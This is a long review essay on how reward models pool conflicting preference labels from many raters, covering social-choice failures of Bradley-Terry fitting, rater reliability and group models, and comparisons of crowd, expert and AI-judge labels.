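Developers usually fit one reward model to preference labels from dozens or hundreds of people, without accounting for who gave each label. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one, the other 40 prefer the long one, and nobody would change their mind if asked again. The Bradley-Terry model gives the short answer a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would give the same difference if every rater picked the short answer 60% of the time. The model treats conflicting labels as randomness in people's choices, so it can't distinguish a lasting disagreement between two groups from indecision among individual raters.

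A weak penalty for departing from the starting model exaggerates this lead. With a penalty of 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer about 98% of the time if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with no penalty, the policy always gives the answer that a bare majority of raters prefers. A tiny shift in opinion that changes which answer has the majority then reverses the output completely.

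Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the underlying problem hidden context. Raters base their judgements on things the reward model does not receive as input, such as their own tastes or circumstances.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more options, a single reward may not favour the majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count. Zhao and colleagues applied the same rule to queries, but here the voters are people. The theorem holds if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option any score.

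The reason is that, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

σ(rᵢ − r₁) + σ(rᵢ − r₂) + … = share preferring i to 1 + share preferring i to 2 + …

If the left side were smaller, the program could lower the loss by raising option i's score. The right side is the option's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left side grows with rᵢ, so an option with more wins ends up with a higher score. (To compare two options' sums properly, each option also counts as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides.)

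Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green for all five people and beats blue for two, so it has 7 wins. Blue has 6 wins and green has 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five prefer blue to red.

The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Under these scores, 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% do. With the same weak penalty as before, the trained model would answer "red" about 95% of the time.

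Whether this is a fault depends on how much each person values each option, which the rankings don't record. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0. If the three blue supporters value red at 0.9, red is worth 4.7 in total and blue only 3. Red is then a good compromise, because two people get their favourite and three get something nearly as good. If they value red at 0.1, its total falls to 2.3, and blue would have been better.

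A compromise makes no sense if the question has a right answer that three of the five people know, or if the system could simply ask each user which colour they want. Another problem is that red wins only because the data include green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2, but with three near-identical greens, red leads blue by 17 wins to 12. A developer can change the winner by changing which other answers raters see, even if nobody's opinion of red or blue changes.

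Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat red's win as a fault and propose using a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment beats it, on average, in a majority vote. An option that beats every rival head to head gets all the probability, so blue wins here. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, each colour gets a third. The researchers prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to be preferred at least half the time over any rival model, leads to such a lottery. But the lottery would still choose blue if the blue supporters valued red at 0.9, even though red would then be the better compromise.

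### How much value a single reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take the ratio that Zhao and colleagues used for queries and apply it to a population of users who want different things. This ratio, called distortion, is the average value of the best achievable policy divided by that of the learned policy, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user values each option between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

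P(user prefers x to y) = σ( β × (value of x − value of y) )

Here β measures how accurately people choose and is unrelated to the training penalty. At β = 5, a user picks the better option 99% of the time when the options differ in value by 1, and 73% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

With unlimited comparisons and no penalty for leaving the starting model, they proved that the distortion of the Borda count, and so of RLHF, is at least roughly β and at most proportional to β². The later formula by Alipour and Goyal lowers the upper limit to roughly β. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, and maximal lotteries achieve this limit. For β = 5, the limits are 5.1 for the Borda count and 2.5 for maximal lotteries.

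These limits are finite only because people's choices are partly random. Suppose 40% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while 60% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A is worth 0.4 on average and B only 0.12. At β = 5, the 60% choose A about a quarter of the time, so A wins 56% of all comparisons. At β = 20, they hardly ever choose A, and its share falls to 41%. B then wins, although its average value is less than a third of A's. Greater accuracy makes the outcome worse because the majority's mistakes were the only evidence in the comparisons that their preference for B was weak.

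The guarantee for RLHF also weakens in conditions closer to practice. When the trained model must stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The distortion has no limit if the developer does not draw the two answers in each pair independently. Nash learning keeps its limit of about β/2 in both cases. These figures describe the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much value real chatbots lose.

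### When a reward model can see more

Raters sometimes disagree in ways that no single ranking can represent. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), two thirds of choices favour answer 1 over answer 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. To match each result, a reward would have to score the favoured answer ln 2 higher than the other. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but they have to add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it started. The best a single reward can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

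A reward model scores each answer from its representation, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Two answers with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues divide the model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. A richer representation lowers the embedding loss but tends to raise the agreement cost, because the model can tell apart answers whose pooled preferences form cycles.

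The researchers found this pattern in synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. Total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, which suggests that a reward model can have too much information about the answers.

That last suggestion is doubtful. A model can always give the extra detail in a richer representation no weight, so its best possible fit can't be worse. In the three-answer example, a representation that fails to distinguish answers 1 and 3 also gives a prediction of 50% for every pair. The total error is the same as with the full representation, but some of it has moved from one part to the other. Where the measured total rose, imperfect fitting is a likely cause. It is safer to conclude that a reward model with a richer representation will not remove the error that comes from people's disagreement.

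### Repairing the vote by changing the data

A developer can prevent some of these failures by changing how much each comparison counts. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia et al., 2025) shows that near-duplicate answers can distort the standard fit, as the extra greens did, and proves that a weighted fit, which gives less weight to answers that resemble others, avoids this. In the colour example, such weights should stop extra greens from increasing red's lead, but red would still win as long as one green remained. The paper also proves that weights cannot solve the larger problem, because for any RLHF algorithm there is a population of just two groups for which the learned reward is arbitrarily far from the average of people's own rewards.

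Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, examine a failure that Ge and colleagues reported in 2024, in which the best-fitting reward can rank answer B above answer A even though every voter prefers A. This violates Pareto optimality, the requirement that a voting rule respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind voters that are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large group of people is rarely unanimous.

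In their model, each voter scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and so does the learned reward. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two scores counts as a large error for one side. Fitting the reward therefore keeps the weights small and uses them mainly for comparisons that are common or involve big differences between the answers. As a side effect, the learned reward can misrank two answers that differ only slightly, even when all the voters agree on which is better.

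Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they could restore Pareto optimality under some further assumptions by changing the data so that the two options in every comparison differed by the same amount and the differences were spread evenly over every direction in the feature space.

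No real dataset looks like that, but the result suggests that developers could get closer to it by selecting or reweighting comparisons. No one has yet proved that this would be enough, and the reward can contradict majority preferences even with the ideal data. Dong and colleagues overstate this work when they credit it with showing that reweighting can enforce both unanimous and majority preferences.

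### Error or difference

How a developer should treat conflicting labels depends on whether an annotator made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets of chatbot answers that kept each annotator's label. MultiPref has four labels for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

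The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
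| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters compared two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. A rater could prefer either without making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of them.

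The figures probably understate error somewhat. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other on how to sort them. An annotator who chose the longer answer may have wanted the detail, or may have taken length as a sign of quality without checking the content. The researchers also set aside weak preferences, which removed many of the pairs where careless mistakes were most likely. Still, there would have to be a lot of hidden error for mistakes to be the main cause of disagreement.

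Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' predictions reflect these splits. They trained Bradley-Terry models on the majority label for each pair and recorded the average probability the models assigned to the answer they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.722 |
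| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.820 | 0.731 |

The models' preferences were about as strong on split pairs as on pairs with high agreement. Majority labels make this likely, because a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a four-to-none vote. Training the MultiPref model on every individual label weakened its preferences overall, but they were still about as strong on split pairs (0.663 on average) as on high-agreement pairs (0.669).

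A partial remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people will judge the answer differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a model would pick out the pair that split raters when the other pair had high agreement. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, while the best models with ranges reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy. A developer could use them to find some contested pairs, but would miss many others.

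### Estimating each rater's reliability

If raters share a goal and differ only in how well they judge it, the answers of better raters should count for more. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker a competency c between −1 and 1:

P(worker prefers A to B) = σ( c × (score of A − score of B) )

A competency of 1 gives the usual Bradley-Terry model, 0 describes a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 describes someone who systematically favours the worse option. The program estimates the competencies from the current scores, then the scores from the competencies, and repeats. It needs no test questions with known answers. It did better than earlier methods on real and synthetic data, especially when there were many spammers.

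In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) ask every rater about every pair, then take a weighted vote on each label, giving more weight to raters who tend to agree with the rest. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points.

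Both methods treat agreement with the crowd as evidence of skill, so they misjudge raters who honestly want something else. Suppose 11 of 15 raters choose fast hops over high ones 80% of the time, and the other 4 choose high hops 80% of the time. A plain fit to the pooled answers gives fast hops a lead of 0.58. A reliability model can fit the answers better by giving the four raters a competency of −1, which counts each of their votes for a high hop as a vote for a fast one. The lead then rises to 1.39, the same as if only the other 11 had taken part.

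Chhan and colleagues tested a similar crowd on a simulated hopping robot. Eleven simulated raters wanted speed and four wanted height. Early in the robot's training, the method gave the majority weights above roughly zero and the minority weights below it, so the minority had little or no positive influence.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) deliberately reverses such raters' answers. This is right if a rater has confused the left and right keys. But the comparisons cannot show which group of raters has confused them, because reversing every score and every rater's trust value fits the data equally well. The method starts with equal trust in every rater, so the larger group determines the direction of the scores. In synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. By the same logic, it would reverse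 a knowledgeable rater's correct answers on a subject that most of the crowd gets wrong.

Giving each rater a single reliability value can also lower their weight on one subject because they disagree with the crowd on another. For example, someone who agrees with the crowd about grammar but not about politics gets a lower weight on both.

### Modelling several groups

The alternative is to keep the different preferences apart. Chhan and colleagues showed that the weights from their method can help with this too. In a simulated crowd of 150, they used the weights to sort raters into a majority and a minority, then worked out each group's labels separately. The error was about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. This worked only while the groups disagreed about the robot's behaviour. After more training, the faster hops were usually also the higher ones, so the minority could no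 longer be detected in the data.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) trains four reward networks on top of a shared one and combines their outputs with weights that depend on the clip. With Uni-RLHF labels from about 100 crowdworkers, agents trained on the combined reward averaged 84.3 across six simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for agents trained with a single reward network of the same design. The difference was negligible with labels from only 10 annotators, and there was no gain on tasks such as closing a window, where annotators nearly always agreed.

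These results suggest that a single network does not combine the criteria of a large crowd well. But PrefMoE's weights depend on the clip, not the rater, so it still produces one score when two people disagree about the same clip. It can capture that people judge different kinds of behaviour by different standards, but not that raters differ from one another in what they want.

PrefMoE also keeps mistaken labels in the data. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE retained 88% of its original score, while the single network retained 74%. They suggest that PrefMoE assigns the corrupted pairs mainly to one general-purpose network, which protects the others. The wrong labels still influence that network, and its output contributes to the final reward.

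Kim and colleagues go further and give each group a share of the output. They want a model to give each answer at least roughly as often as people rank it first, without knowing who belongs to which group. They infer the possible group sizes from the comparisons. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. In the colour example, the lowest win rates are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares.

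Pairwise comparisons do not always determine what share of people rank each answer first. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if all six possible orders are equally common, but in that case a third of people rank B first, while nobody does in the first population. Kim and colleagues therefore work with the whole range of shares that fit the data. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

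A proportional model represents groups fairly but doesn't necessarily please more people. If 60% of users prefer blue and 40% prefer red, a model that answers in those proportions, regardless of who is asking, gives 52% of users their favourite colour (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Always answering "blue" would satisfy 60%, and asking each user first could satisfy everyone.

Proportionality is harmful when the minority is mistaken. Suppose 30% of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a drug because it is better written. A proportional model would give the wrong dose about 30% of the time, whereas a reliability model would probably learn to discount those raters. If the two answers differed only in tone, discounting those raters would discard a legitimate preference.

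Rater error and a difference in preference can produce identical comparisons, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish them. Test questions with known answers can help, though they take time and some reliability models are designed to work without them. A rater who answers these questions correctly but still disagrees with the crowd elsewhere probably has a different preference. To use this evidence, the developer must record who gave each label, which public preference datasets often leave out.

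## Crowd labels, expert labels and AI judges compared

The MultiPref dataset records which labels came from experts, so researchers can check whether hiring different people would have produced different data. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ran this check on all 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers in the dataset. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair.

The crowd and the experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule used to settle a pool's verdict when its two members disagreed. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner.

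Jha then ranked the six models that had written the answers, and got the same ranking from the crowd's labels as from the experts'.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

A ranking of models depends only on their total wins. Suppose the crowd prefers one model to another in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 results, 46 in each direction, the first model still has 550 wins. But a reward model learns from each pair separately, and 92 of its training examples now have the opposite label.

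The reward model wouldn't necessarily learn something different. Fitting a reward also averages over similar pairs, so scattered reversals do little harm, as in Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels. Reversals with a common cause do more harm. If the crowd tends to choose confident answers and the experts cautious ones, a reward model trained on crowd labels will learn to reward confidence. This won't show up in the ranking if both models are confident equally often. Jha did not train a reward model on either set of labels, and presents the effect on training as a conjecture.

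The stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38% chance that those two would swap places. For evenly spaced models, Jha calculates that at least one would change rank 28% of the time in a list of six, 86% of the time in a list of ten, and almost always in a list of twenty.

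Longer lists are surely more fragile, but these exact percentages are rough. Jha takes some confidence in them from a separate test, in which resampling the real data also moved at least one model 28% of the time. That match looks like a coincidence, because the real models were not evenly spaced, and if one pair has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance that at least one model moves can't be as low as 28%.

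### Whether expertise explains the gap

In MultiPref, the two experts who labelled each pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time. About a quarter of the dataset's labels are ties, and the rest favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1. If "disagreed" means that the experts made different choices among first answer, second answer and tie, two people choosing at random in those proportions would disagree about 64% of the time, so the experts did only a little better than chance.

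With this much disagreement inside a pool, two pools can contradict each other even if their members are exactly alike. Suppose that on every pair a share p of all raters, crowd and expert, would choose answer A and a share q would choose B. Among the pairs where both pools of two are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

2p²q² / (p² + q²)²

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this comes to 11%, more than the 9.2% that Jha found. A 9.2% reversal rate can therefore arise even if expertise makes no difference. Expertise may still have mattered, because real pairs vary and clear-cut ones would lower the calculated rate.

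Jha's second dataset shows a gap of about the same size, even though neither group of labellers was a lay crowd. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and compares the benchmark's authors with experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

A direct test would need two more crowdworkers for each pair in MultiPref, so that researchers could split the four into two pools of two and repeat the analysis. If the two crowd pools also chose opposite winners on about 9% of unanimous pairs, none of the original gap could be credited to expertise. If they did so on 3%, about 6 percentage points would remain unexplained.

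Even those 6 points might come from something other than subject knowledge. MultiPref's raters were recruited through Prolific and, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, counted as experts if they had a graduate degree in the relevant field. People with graduate degrees may also differ from other raters in age, income or reading habits. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a test in urban India in which two groups of lay people chose between two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. In the more educated group 64% chose Verity, compared with 28% in the less educated group. That 36-point gap is far larger than MultiPref's, although neither group consisted of medical experts.

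A third group with graduate degrees in unrelated subjects would help to separate the two explanations. If subject knowledge is the cause, they should agree with the crowd. Defining experts by their degrees may also be too loose to reveal an effect. *ExpertQA* (2023) required formal education in the field and at least three years of work in it, and some of the studies below used only licensed professionals.

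### Lay and expert judges field by field

The clearest gap between expert and general readers comes from creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and writers trained in master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) each wrote short passages in the style of a well-known author. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them, and both groups answered the same two questions. In the first round, the AI models worked from instructions and examples. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works.

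| Share choosing the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Further training, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Further training, better written | 58% | 70% |

(The first two rows convert the study's odds ratios into percentages.)

When the AI was given only instructions, general readers preferred its writing, while trained writers preferred the human passages. After the AI was trained further, both groups preferred its writing. The gap between the groups therefore depends on the passages being compared as well as on who the raters are. In the first round, the trained writers had penalised clichés and other signs of machine writing, most of which the further training removed.

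General readers barely agreed about quality (0.08, where 0 is chance), while trained readers reached 0.41. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this, because general readers have varied tastes. Trained readers may agree more because they see more in a text, or because similar programmes taught them to like similar things. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own.

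Evidence from medicine is more mixed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency, and thought it the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters, who were asked how trustworthy, useful and easy to understand the answers were, gave all three chatbots similarly good marks. Because the two groups rated different qualities, the results don't show that they would have disagreed if asked to rate the same ones.

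In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians ranked the same systems, and both groups most often put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. The individual physicians' ratings hardly agreed with each other (0.109 on a scale with a maximum of 1), so this is another case where inconsistent individual labels produced a stable overall ranking.

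People can also agree on which answer is better but differ in how often they find errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. The expert found factual errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 46% and the advanced evaluator in 33%. Pairwise comparisons would record nearly the same labels from all three. The difference would matter if both answers contained errors and the rater had to decide which errors were worse.

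In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists compared chatbots' answers to mental health questions with answers that therapists had posted on a public forum. Both groups rated the chatbots higher on clarity, respect, support and overall liking, though the evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were so few of them. The therapists also found the chatbots' answers more professionally acceptable. Forum posts may not be therapists' best work, which would raise the chatbots' relative ratings from both groups.

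*ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study of sleep advice in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathic than those of sleep specialists. Professionals also found ChatGPT more empathic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful. This is what one would expect if people need training to judge advice but not to judge tone.

Evidence from law and code is more limited. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source. The experiments did not measure whether lawyers would have thought acting on the advice was wise. *From Generic to Personalized* (2026), a small study of code review, found that preferences varied with both experience and the type of developer, with no simple split between novices and experts.

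Across these fields, lay people and experts seem to differ most when the more polished answer has less substance, as with fluent but clichéd prose or kind but less useful sleep advice. They tend to agree when the same answer is better on both. Most of the medical samples are too small to support more than a tentative conclusion.

### Rubrics written by experts

Developers increasingly ask experts to write rubrics rather than compare answers. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. For a question about chest pain, it might award points for telling the person to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting that they wait until morning. An AI model then checks each new answer against the rubric.

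HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI built it to test models, but developers can also use rubrics as rewards in training, which Gehrmann describes as a popular approach.

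A rubric avoids some of the losses that come with comparisons. It can penalize a dangerous dose much more than a typo. The physician who writes it has to think about the dose before seeing any answers, so a well-written answer can't distract them from it. Once an expert has written the rubric, it can be used to score any number of answers. But it doesn't account for strengths or mistakes its author didn't anticipate, which a person comparing two answers might notice.

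The AI that applies the rubric can also make mistakes. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 for scoring, and The Decoder's *openai says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the typical criterion, but it is an easy standard to meet if doctors often disagree.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small test of training with a reward specified separately for each prompt. A majority of non-expert raters preferred the trained model to the original in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. For a panel of four AI judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. Excluding ties, people favoured the trained model 85% of the time and the AI judges 83%, but the AI judges picked a winner in many pairs that people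 rated as ties.

### AI judges and whom they resemble

Other developers have an AI make the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, AI annotators received nearly the same guidelines as human annotators. The AI annotators also saw up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled pairs, with notes on each pair's subject, how objective the question was and what a good answer needed. In later stages, some of them could search the web. The human guidelines also mentioned using language models and web search, so the human labels were not purely human.

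Miranda and colleagues, who built MultiPref, needed people for only about 37% of the labels in their mix of human and AI judgements. GPT-4 supplied the rest. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. The researchers suggest that simple prompts don't need a human label, and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for an AI.

Jha had three fairly small open models each judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on pairs where a judge gave the same verdict after Jha swapped the order of the answers. Over all pairs, the gaps were smaller, at 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges the gap could have been due to chance.

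The lean suggests that the two pools differ systematically, since a judge should agree equally often with two random samples of the same people. But the judges' other faults were larger. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only the reply format for one judge, that judge repeated its earlier verdict just 47% of the time.

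Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a wider gap with professionals. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared two AI answers to each of 25 prompts in their own field. GPT-4 and lay people recruited through Prolific judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% and with psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%.

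The written explanations suggest a reason. The psychologists objected to an answer that offered a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and the dietitians flagged misleading claims about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, whereas the experts worried about overwhelming a client. However, each field had only 25 prompts, so a gap of 16 to 20 points is four or five prompts, and the 4-point rise in agreement from instructing GPT-4 to act as an expert is one prompt.

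Jha suggests that AI judges may lean towards the crowd because developers trained them on crowd preferences, but could not test this without knowing the judges' training data. AI judges could also agree with crowdworkers because some crowdworkers paste tasks into a chatbot and copy its verdicts. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing a way to detect unreliable labellers, but nobody has established how common copying was in MultiPref.

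AI judges don't always resemble the crowd. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked experts, crowdworkers and AI models to rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Agreement was typically 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between an AI and the experts' middle rating. The AI models agreed with experts most on the questions where experts agreed with each other, but crowdworkers showed little sign of this pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models were closer than crowdworkers to the original human coders in 11 of 14 research papers, though average agreement was low for both.

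The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that the studies asked different questions. Jha and Szymanski asked for an overall preference, which leaves the judge to decide what matters. Kumar and colleagues told the AI what to look for and showed it worked examples. But specific questions don't guarantee agreement with experts. When Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time but with the dietitians only 56%.

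Using several AI judges may not help as much as using several people, because a majority vote will repeat any mistake the judges share. In a test of whether summaries were faithful to their source, Gehrmann found that two leading models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The AI judges still predicted the human labels less well than a much smaller model trained for the task.

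### What raters earn and how long they take

Developers buy labels through survey sites such as Prolific, from labelling companies such as Scale AI, or from professionals they approach directly. The number of examples each person labels varies between datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 Scale AI workers labelled an average of 75 examples each for HelpSteer2, while 189 people labelled about 225 each for MultiPref.

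| Study | Raters | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Lay people | $12 an hour |
| *M2-Verify* | People with graduate degrees | About $14 an hour |
| *ExpertQA* | People with three years' work in the field | $15 an hour, plus bonuses |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietitians and psychologists | $75 for 25 comparisons with reasons |
| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* | Members of the public | $10 for about 15 minutes |
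| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* | Licensed therapists | A chance to win $100 |

*M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, used Prolific's filters to find people with graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences. The pay of $14 an hour probably attracted few practising doctors. The raters had completed about 2,500 earlier tasks on average, so they were experienced at online studies. The mental health researchers avoided sites like Prolific when recruiting therapists because they can't reliably verify professional credentials.

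Expert judgement is expensive mainly because it is slow. The raters for *ExpertQA* spent an average of 13.8 minutes on each question and answer, or about $3.50 at their hourly rate. At that price, 5,500 judgements would cost roughly $19,000, whereas Christiano and colleagues paid $36 for 5,500 comparisons of video game clips.

Payment by the task also discourages checking. If a comparison pays 50 cents, a rater who spends two minutes on it earns $15 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes looking up the facts earns $3. *ExpertQA* reduced this pressure by paying a bonus when the work took longer than planned. More detailed instructions may not solve the problem, because crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read them, according to research that Kumar and colleagues cite. Some of the gap between crowd and expert labels may therefore reflect how people were paid, but none of these studies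 varied the pay while keeping the raters and the task the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What expert labels lose

Any one expert's expertise covers very little of what people ask a chatbot. HealthBench used 262 physicians to cover 26 specialties in medicine alone, and *ExpertQA* recruited 484 people to cover a range of academic and professional fields. A dietitian who compares two answers about a tenancy agreement is a lay rater. A developer with a fixed budget can choose between good expert labels on a few subjects and worse lay labels on many.

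Expert labels also can't fully replace users' own judgments. Afolabi and colleagues found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Physicians can judge whether an answer is correct, but patients are better judges of whether they understood it. In the Indian study, many participants thought a consultation should end in treatment, and some saw little value in one without a prescription. A doctor might rightly refuse to reward a chatbot for prescribing needlessly, but labels from doctors alone wouldn't show that patients may ignore the better advice.

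On some questions, such as how many comments a program should have, expert labels reflect only personal taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to compare about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that differed in complexity, comments, structure or readability. AI judges can't replace the experts here, because many of the 13 models in the study chose one style when given a description of it and the opposite style when shown the code.

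Courts sometimes need to know what lay people think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) discusses questions that legal professionals and lay people answer differently, such as whether a customer consented to a hidden fee. Most of the eight AI models it tested gave answers closer to those of lay people. Lawyers' labels would be the wrong data for a system meant to predict how ordinary people understand a contract.

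An expert's honest preference between two answers can leave out their most important judgement. The therapists who rated the chatbots' answers above other therapists' were also asked whether they would recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in a therapy session, and 70% said this was extremely unlikely. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn which answers they liked, but not their view that a chatbot shouldn't be giving this advice.

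## What happens when the learned reward is optimised

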